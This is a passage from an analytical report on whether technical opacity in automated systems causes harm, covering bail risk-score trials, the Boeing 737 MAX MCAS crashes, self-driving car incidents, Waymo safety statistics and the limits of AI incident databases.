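They also estimated that if the county had followed the recommendations automatically, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people, especially those who weren't white. In the published version of the study, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that commissioners clearly outperform the recommendations if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. If it counts for less, it's unclear from the data which is better. So although commissioners often departed from the readable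 score, making them follow it would probably have caused more harm.

Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the printout made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. The formula doesn't use sex, so any such effect would have come from how commissioners responded to the printout. The trial included few women, and these are first-year results.

### Final results and possible explanations

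*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across the whole trial, commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations when they had the printout. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like the 22-year-old in the example, 45% got signature bonds when the printout was available and 58% when it wasn't. Police arrested 28% of people in the group with printouts for a new crime and 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The printout also didn't significantly change violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness, so it did no measurable harm but didn't bring the improvements the county had hoped for.

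The researchers suggest two likely reasons. One is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail itself had little effect, which would limit the benefit of even a perfect score. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that held for people with a score of 5, imposing cash bail on 13 more of every 100 would prevent fewer than one incident (13 × 0.05 = 0.65).

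The trial's design may also have hidden part of the effect on decisions. The same commissioners handled cases with and without printouts, so they may have learned from the scores and applied what they learned to all cases, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data and simulated judges to examine how design choices, such as how cases are assigned to judges, can affect an experiment's estimates. Imai and colleagues did check whether one case affected the next and found no evidence that it did.

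### Judges and recommendations in Kentucky

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges' responses to a score can fade over time and differ between places. Unlike the Dane County results, this evidence is observational, because the state changed its rules for everyone instead of assigning cases at random.

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened after Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. A trial that ended after a few months could have badly overestimated the long-term effect.

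Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a score from the effect of the advice attached to it. Kentucky's judges already received risk scores, but from June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for people with low or moderate scores. Nothing changed for people with high scores. Albright compared how decisions changed in the two groups, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, but not of other changes that affected only one.

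The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50%, or 10 to 15 percentage points, although it gave judges no new information about risk. Albright thinks this happened because a judge who follows official advice gets less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, judges care less about being able to read the formula than about who will be blamed for a mistake.

The recommendation also widened racial gaps. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the advice. Someone who inspected only the formula would have missed this, since it gave the same advice to everyone with the same score.

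### An opaque model on the same bail cases

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a black-box system, the open-weight large language model Llama 3, on the Dane County cases. They gave it the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA recommendations, its decisions would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the commissioners did. Llama 3 is an old general-purpose model that nobody had trained for bail decisions, so a newer or specialised one might do better. But neither Llama 3 nor the PSA had the police account or the lawyers' arguments, and this missing information may have mattered more than whether anyone could follow the calculation.

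MASAI and the Dane County trial show that a black-box system can work well in practice and that a legible score can change very little. They can't show that opacity is harmless, because the tasks were so different. A suspicious mammogram leads to further tests that can confirm or rule out cancer, and doctors can treat the cancers they find. Cash bail, by contrast, apparently changed few people's behaviour.

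A direct test would randomly assign commissioners to receive either a points score or an equally accurate black-box score. This should be possible for bail, since Jung and colleagues' two-variable rule performed almost identically to a random forest. Any difference in outcomes would then come mainly from how commissioners used a score whose calculation they couldn't see.

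## Accident investigations and crash rates in aviation and driving

The best-known recent failure of an automated system in aviation involved a short rule written by engineers, while self-driving cars rely on neural networks. Flying and driving are too different to compare directly, but investigators' records show what part, if any, opacity played in each failure.

### How a short rule crashed two aircraft

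Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, and mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If pilots applied thrust, the nose could rise further and the wings could lose lift. Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. In simplified form, it worked like this:

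1. When the flaps are up and the pilots are flying manually, read the angle of attack from one sensor.
2. If the angle is too high, tilt the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees.
3. If the pilots move the stabiliser back with their electric trim switches, wait five seconds and return to step 1.

A sensor stuck on a high reading would trigger step 2 repeatedly, whatever the aircraft was doing. If the pilots undid only 1 degree of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 4.5 degrees from where it started after three cycles. Pulling back on the control column moves the elevator, but this smaller surface can't overcome a stabiliser that has tilted too far.

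The day before the first crash, a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated on the next flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next morning, 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

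On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the thrust stayed at its take-off setting while the pilots found it harder, and finally impossible, to counter MCAS. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

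Investigators disagreed about how far to blame the crews. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). Ethiopia's named MCAS as the only probable cause. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted the probable cause to include the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB (2023) also complained that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Both sides accepted that a false sensor reading had set off MCAS.

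### What pilots and regulators didn't know

An engineer with the specification could follow every step of MCAS, so it was not technically opaque, but pilots didn't know it existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces this to Boeing's aim of sparing airlines the cost of simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

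On 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who approved the request didn't know about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

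Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Boeing disputes parts of it. The company says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, described it as new and disclosed its wider operating range. An international review found that the information reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, so nobody there had complete information.

Even inside Boeing, people misunderstood the rule. In December 2015, an engineer asked about the angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors: "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation?" Six months later, another engineer asked what would happen if the reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. These mistakes happened even though the rule was readable and any of them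 could have checked the specification.

The safety assessment also understated what MCAS could do. The original design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and the 2016 redesign raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing didn't update the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's wider role at low speeds, and its simulator tests of unwanted activation never let the stabiliser travel the full 2.5 degrees.

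Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". At about 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reach its limit in just over nine. Six internal Boeing documents repeated the test pilot's result between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

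Because of these assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, rather than a "hazardous" one, which may occur up to once in ten million. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the 737 MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, or a million sensor-hours, and one sensor had failed in this way. A single failure is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but a rate of one in a million would be within the limit for a major failure and ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

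Investigators identified MCAS as a major factor soon after the first crash, probably partly because the system was simple. On 10 November 2018, 12 days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a message describing MCAS. The following month, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. As with Robodebt, the harm continued well after people had identified the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

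### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Self-driving cars use neural networks to recognise what is around them. Official findings on crashes involving three companies' cars mostly identify causes other than unforeseeable faults in these networks.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

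The inconsistent classification was a failure of perception, but Uber's engineers had chosen to discard the tracking history. They had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. To avoid braking for false alarms, they made the car wait one second between detecting an emergency and acting. At 43 miles per hour, a car travels about 19 metres in that time. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

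The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly and supervising its drivers badly. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact. It was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact.

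California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits that month over its conduct after the crash, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

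Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires a human driver to stay attentive. In March 2018, it steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB attributed the steering error to the system's limitations and also criticised Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers' attention. In April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes, NHTSA also found that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for what it let drivers do, and it linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry because crashes continued after the update.

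| | Perception | Design choices | Supervision | Conduct after crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uber** | Never recognised a pedestrian | Discarded tracking history and delayed braking | Distracted driver, with no second person in the car | Suspended road tests |
| **Cruise** | Mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | Pulled over automatically after a side impact | No driver in the car | Left the dragging out of reports |
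| **Tesla** | Steered out of a lane | Allowed use on unsuitable roads | Weak checks on drivers' attention | Filed some crash reports months late, according to NHTSA |

Technical opacity could have contributed to the errors in the perception column. Anyone with access could have read the Uber and Cruise rules in the next column, and managers could have foreseen, without understanding a neural network, that one tired or bored person might stop watching the road. The Uber investigators worked out what had gone wrong from the software's log of classifications, without tracing how the network had produced them. The log was less useful for prevention, since nobody could have learned beforehand, by reading the network, that it would fail to recognise this woman with a bicycle.

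### Waymo's record

The best evidence on how often self-driving cars crash comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and rely on neural networks to perceive the road and predict what other road users will do.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The comparison group was human-driven vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways, and the researchers adjusted the human rate for the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They calculated

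*reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile / human crashes per mile)*

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% |

Waymo itself reported similar results for 96 million miles up to June 2025, with 91% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths and 80% fewer that caused any injury.

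The human benchmark is open to several criticisms. Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report almost all of its own, so the researchers increased the human rate to compensate. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which means multiplying the police figure by 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47. If the police had in fact recorded every injury crash, Waymo's 80% reduction would shrink to

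*1 − 0.20 × 1.47 = 71%*

The adjustment therefore affects the size of the result but can't explain it away.

The average human driver is also a low standard in some ways, since the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. An insurance claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

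Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote both studies, and the company supplies the mileage data and has a commercial interest in the results. Outsiders can check part of the work because NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies must file, but they can't independently repeat all of it. The results also don't cover every kind of driving. Waymo only began offering motorway rides to the public in November 2025, and it chooses where and in what weather its cars operate.

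Injury rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, a school district in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December to correct the software. It had already issued recalls after its cars hit a pickup truck being towed, a utility pole, and gates and chains. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

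These incidents show that Waymo's software has faults that testing didn't catch. They don't reverse the overall comparison, which counts every reported injury crash in the period it covers. In the conditions where Waymo drives, its record is strong evidence that a technically opaque system can cause much less harm than the human drivers it replaces. The record can't show whether a more legible system would be even safer, because nobody has built one that can drive in a city this well.

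### How many miles without a death are enough

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage says little about them. Suppose a system has an unknown chance *p* of a fatal failure in each mile, and it has driven *n* miles without one. If the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

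*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 / n*

After a million miles without a death, the true rate could therefore still be as high as three per million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving system is no worse, it would need to cover

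*3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles*

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault. Counting this death changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.74 and raises the required distance to 435 million miles. Over 96 million miles, the upper limit would be 4.9 deaths per 100 million miles. The comparison is also rough because the national figure includes motorways and rural roads, and a crash between two vehicles counts once in the national total but could appear in both vehicles' records.

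The calculation assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Each software update creates a slightly different system, so strictly speaking the count should restart. In practice, engineers assume that most of the earlier evidence carries over, and they use more frequent events, such as serious injuries, as an early sign of the death rate. The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude from a general-purpose AI model's clean record.

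### What safety engineers use besides readable rules

Since no practical amount of testing can rule out very rare failures, engineers try to stop a single failure from causing a disaster. One method is *redundancy*, the use of a second component that can reveal or make up for a fault in the first. If two sensors each fail once in a million hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in a trillion hours. Real failures are less independent, since ice or a flock of birds can disable both sensors.

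MCAS had no such protection. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) notes that relying on one sensor went against established engineering principles and an FAA requirement. Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker. That version uses at least two sensors, acts only once per activation, and switches off when the pilot pulls back on the control column. The two versions were about equally easy for an engineer to read.

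Redundancy can protect against faults in neural networks too, if the backup works differently from the network. A radar can trigger emergency braking without classifying an obstacle as a bicycle or a pedestrian. The braking system that Uber switched off could have been such a backup. A second copy of the same network would be much less useful, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

Engineers use *hazard analysis* to decide where such protection is needed. They list the ways each part could fail, work out the consequences, and set a maximum acceptable rate according to the severity. They may also work backwards from a disaster to find the combinations of failures that could produce it. Boeing's "major" rating meant it didn't have to do either of these more detailed analyses for MCAS, although they could have revealed the danger of a single faulty sensor. Engineers can use hazard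 analysis without understanding a network's inner workings, because they only need to consider what happens if a component gives a wrong output. But the method depends on people imagining the right failures and being honest about how users will react.

*Staged release* limits the harm from failures that nobody imagined. A company might start with safety drivers, then carry its own employees, and then open one city to the public before adding others. If a robotaxi service completes 100,000 trips without a serious injury, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 under the 3/*n* rule. Expanding at once to ten million trips could then cause 300 serious injuries, while expanding to 200,000 would cause at most about six before the company had much better evidence. Aircraft makers test prototypes thoroughly but then sell the same design around the world, so the 737 MAX fleet had grown to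 roughly 250 aircraft when the first one crashed.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance, whether or not anyone suspects a defect. This lets regulators notice patterns across companies, and it gave NHTSA grounds to penalise Cruise. But the rules cover only crashes, so they would not necessarily have revealed Waymo's trouble with school buses, which the Austin school district found using cameras on the buses.

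Aviation has also long had reporting duties, and the Lion Air case shows how much can depend on one report. The captain of the flight before the crash was required to record every known or suspected defect, but he did not write that his crew had needed to cut power to the stabiliser. If he had, the mechanics would have had a reason to look further, and the next crew would have known which switches to use. Boeing's engineers did not tell the FAA about their doubts over the single sensor, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that no rule specifically required them to.

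## Comparing cases and counting incidents

Safety investigators examine aircraft accidents one by one and publish their findings. Nobody does this for automated decision systems in general, so researchers often turn to public databases of AI incidents, which rely mainly on news reports. These databases list thousands of incidents, but they don't record the information needed to count how many involve opaque systems and how many involve legible ones. Even an accurate count could lead to the wrong conclusion.

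### How an incident gets into a database

Anyone can submit a news report or other document to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses count if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. It usually isn't a near miss if the robot shuts itself down. The editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true. By March 2026 the database contained 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

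The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, automates this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keep roughly 10 to 30. The models also group reports of the same event, but an article that appears more than four days later is likely to be counted as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for years could therefore be counted many times.

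The AIAAIC Repository covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) report that the repository listed 1,009 incidents in September 2024. They object that some entries, such as one about smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, have little to do with any AI application.

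These entry rules affect any comparison between opaque and legible systems. The OECD's monitor starts from news events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition and self-driving cars. A story about a faulty benefits formula may not have any of these tags, so the monitor will probably miss many failures of legible rules.

An incident can also be any size. The AI Incident Database groups the Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) with 13 other reports under a single incident, although later reviews identified about 44,000 wrong fraud findings. A message in which Google's chatbot told one student to die also counts as a single incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the field's unsolved problems, when to count a repeated failure as one incident or many.

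### Whether anyone records opacity

AIAAIC has a field for transparency. Agarwal and Nene include this field in the standard format they propose for all databases, and define transparency as a system's clarity, accessibility and accountability to users and others, including the ability to challenge it. Their definition combines technical opacity, secrecy and contestability in one field. The AI Incident Database has no transparency field among its basic fields. It hosts several optional classification schemes, one of which records the technology used, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

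One of these schemes, from MIT, has a category for "lack of transparency or interpretability". According to figures from the AI Incident Database, software classified 261 of 988 incidents as AI system failures and 253 of those as a lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight for a lack of transparency, or less than 1% of the total. This count may miss incidents in which opacity contributed to harm, because the software appears to give each incident one main label. A crash in which a neural network misread the road would count as a lack of capability, however opaque the network was.

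*AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) is probably the published analysis that comes closest to coding opacity. It covers 54 systems from incidents whose reports mentioned data. The researchers searched for public documents about each system and couldn't identify the underlying model for 29 of them. The other 25 met an average of two out of ten criteria for disclosing the data behind them.

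This study measures secrecy, not technical opacity. It also covers only systems involved in incidents, so it can't show whether other systems are better documented.

### Why the counts mislead

Suppose organisations use 800 legible systems and 200 opaque ones, and 2% of each kind cause harm. Journalists are more interested in the opaque ones, so a larger share of the opaque systems' failures reaches a database.

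| | Legible systems | Opaque systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 800 | 200 |
| Systems that cause harm | 16 | 4 |
| Share of harmful systems that someone reports | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 |
| Reports | 4 | 3 |
| Reports per 100 systems in use | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Opaque systems look three times as risky, though the true risk is the same. In general,

*apparent relative risk = true relative risk × relative chance of a report*

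Unequal reporting can also hide a real difference. For example, 8 of 200 opaque systems (4%) and 16 of 800 legible ones (2%) might cause harm. If people reported a quarter of the harmful opaque systems and half of the harmful legible ones, there would be two reports of opaque systems and eight of legible ones. Both types would have one report per 100 systems, although the opaque ones were twice as likely to cause harm.

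We don't know which way reporting is skewed. Journalists may prefer stories about mysterious AI, but faults are easier to prove in a rule that people can read and understand. Robodebt's critics, for example, showed its fault with a few payslips. Secrecy probably reduces reports, because people who don't know that software judged them can't complain about it.

Reporting is incomplete. Atherton, one of the AI Incident Database's editors, told TIME that press coverage captures only "a fraction" of the harm people experience. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compiled 9,001 incidents from the three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that companies must make to US financial regulators. Companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 themselves. Five large companies accounted for 76% of the 1,901, partly because many people use their products and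 the press follows them closely.

### The cases side by side

A few well-documented cases can show things that a large database can't, such as who knew about a fault and how long it lasted. In the table below, "years to correction" is the time until the owner or a regulator stopped or changed the system. It is counted from the first known harm for aircraft and cars, from the original 1999 study for the kidney equation, and from first use for the rest.

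| System | Technical opacity | Secrecy | Main cause of failure | Scale | Who found it | Years to correction | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | From recipients | Unlawful income averaging | 433,000 people | Government lawyers, then welfare groups | 4 | Afterwards |
| MiDAS | No | From claimants | Averaging, and silence taken as fraud | 44,000 wrong findings | Claimants' lawyers and federal officials | 2 | Afterwards |
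| Dutch childcare benefits | Unclear | From parents and officials | Citizenship as an input, and all-or-nothing repayment | Tens of thousands of families | A tax authority lawyer, then a regulator | At least 6 | Unclear |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | No | None | Uneven errors between groups | 1,600 applications | The city's own trial | Under 1 | Yes |
| Kidney equation | No | None | Race coefficient | 21,119 records corrected | Researchers | 23 | Yes, but late |
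| Care-management score | Unclear | Partial | Cost used as a proxy for health | Similar tools cover 200 million people a year | Outside researchers | Unknown | By outsiders |
| Epic's first sepsis model | No | Formula withheld | Poor transfer to new hospitals | Over 100 organisations | Nurses, then researchers | 4, incomplete | By outsiders |
| MCAS | No | From pilots | Reliance on one sensor | 346 deaths | Crash investigators | Under 1 | Yes |
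| Uber test car | Partial | Commercial code | Discarded tracking history, distracted driver | 1 death | Crash investigators | Under 1 | Yes |
| Cruise robotaxi | Partial | Commercial code | Pulling over after a misread impact | 1 person dragged | Hired engineers | Under 1 | Yes |
| Tesla Autopilot | Partial | Commercial code | Weak checks on drivers' attention | At least 13 fatal crashes | Federal investigators | Over 7, incomplete | Partly |
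| Waymo and school buses | Partial | Commercial code | Illegal passing | About 20 violations in Austin | A school district | Under 1 | Yes |
| Mammography AI in Sweden | Yes | Commercial code | No failure found | 53,043 women | – | – | Yes |
| Public Safety Assessment in Dane County | No | None | Weak prediction, little effect | One county | Randomised trial | – | Yes |

The table leaves out COMPAS and the 620 credit cutoff, because researchers still disagree about what went wrong with them, or whether anything did.

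These cases qualified because an inquiry, court, audit, trial or safety investigation had documented them in detail. Most are famous failures that governments, journalists and researchers investigated because something seemed wrong, so they are not a random sample. Of the 12 failures, six involved rules that a person with access could read and only four involved neural networks. This doesn't show that legible systems fail more often, because nobody knows how many of each type were in use, and faults in legible systems may be easier to document.

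Similarly, some form of secrecy appears in ten of the 12 failures, but it is also common among systems that work well, including the Swedish mammography software. The cases can still disprove sweeping claims, since they show that readable rules can cause enormous harm and that technically opaque systems can be safe in a particular use.

### Valid targets and testing

A *moderator* is a condition that strengthens, weakens or reverses the link between opacity and harm. For example, good feedback on results weakens the link, because people who can see how well a model works have less need to understand it. Other conditions that researchers propose, such as a badly chosen target, can cause harm in both legible and opaque systems.

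Some systems cause harm because they don't work. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made this argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which criticises policy debates for assuming that AI products do what their sellers promise. They based their classification of failures on 283 reported incidents, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Narayanan's example is hiring software. Vendors advertise audits for bias, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. If such a tool chooses candidates no better than chance, publishing its formula might help critics discredit it but wouldn't improve its choices.

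In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Narayanan and colleagues question whether it is legitimate to base decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of what they will do. One difficulty is that such a system needs an explicit goal in advance. Narayanan argues that officials rarely have one, because they work out what they value by choosing between actual policies. Programmers may then choose whatever target is technically convenient. This objection applies equally to a points score and a neural network.

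The care-management score is the best evidence that the choice of target matters, since changing the target removed most of the measured bias without any change to the inputs or training process. But a valid target isn't enough to prevent harm, since the kidney equation estimated the right quantity and still delayed transplants.

Good predictions also do little if nobody acts on them effectively. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that identify struggling students. A data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial, while Wisconsin's dropout warning system appears to have had little or no effect. The Georgia programme included advice as well as predictions, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the Wisconsin study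 was observational.

Testing before release can catch a bad target, a coding mistake or an unexpected bias. Amsterdam's trial did this while only 1,600 applications were exposed to the system. Liu and colleagues add that buyers can't rely on a vendor's test results, because the vendor usually developed the model for a different population or setting. Epic's first sepsis model performed much worse in outside hospitals than in the company's own tests.

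Some organisations test a system and then ignore the results. Boeing's test pilot found an unwanted MCAS activation "catastrophic" years before the first crash, and Robodebt's trials showed that most people contacted didn't respond. Testing therefore reduces harm only if someone has the authority and the will to delay a release, as Amsterdam's officials did.

### Feedback and the right to challenge

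Mistakes in some systems become apparent during use. Breast cancers that screening misses often cause symptoms later, and a robotaxi company learns quickly when one of its cars hits something. A false debt is much harder to notice. If a frightened person pays it, the agency's records may look the same as if the person had owed the money. Courts get even less feedback on the people they detain before trial. Opacity should matter most in settings like these, where reading the rule may be the only way to find a fault before victims complain.

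However, owners can collect good feedback and not act on it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary had figures showing how many denials were reversed on appeal. Automated monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which older high-risk industries use to find hazards before anyone gets hurt.

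Contestability matters partly because of who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an agency's software wrongly claims that 10,000 people owe money, and 40% of them reply and prove they don't. If the agency treats silence as agreement, 6,000 false debts remain. If it has to check payslips before claiming money from anyone who doesn't reply, it could remove most of those too, without changing the formula or its accuracy.

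Robodebt and MiDAS both put the burden on the accused. A lawyer for Michigan claimants told The Guardian that many people may not have realised they could appeal, and those who did appeal faced lengthy hearings. Proper checks and appeals require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors emerge, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

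Appeals also have limits. When Robodebt's victims won at the tribunal, the department corrected their cases but kept using the rule. A patient whose kidney function was slightly overestimated had no decision to appeal, and probably didn't know anything was wrong. An airline passenger can't appeal at all. Being able to contest a decision therefore protects people best when they know about it, have time to respond, and can get the rule changed as well as their own result.

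### Scale, incentives and power

Automation can quickly turn a minor fault into a major one. Robodebt sent as many letters in a week as the number of files officials had previously reviewed in a year. At that speed, thousands of people can receive false debt notices before the first complaint is resolved. If opacity delays an investigation, each extra week affects thousands more.

Although scale multiplies harm while a fault continues, it can also make the fault easier to find and correct. A repeated error leaves a pattern, whereas the odd decisions of 100 officials may look like unrelated mistakes. Waymo could update its whole fleet after the school bus violations, and a single national policy restored waiting time to thousands of kidney patients.

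Deployers' incentives help explain why several known faults continued. The Australian government expected large savings from Robodebt, and Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. In Michigan, a fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million by 2016, and legislators voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state's budget. MiDAS only started in October 2013, so it can't explain all of that growth, but the state had less reason to question fraud findings that brought in money.

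*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC and attributed many of them to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law. News reports may mention such causes more readily than technical ones, because it is easier for a reporter to interview a manager than to inspect a model.

Almost every organisation wants to save money, so incentives are easy to blame after a disaster. That explanation would be more convincing if researchers compared similar deployers with different incentives. Financial pressure can also encourage safety, because a robotaxi company may lose its permits after one bad crash, as Cruise did. An agency that issues a false debt, by contrast, may collect the money.

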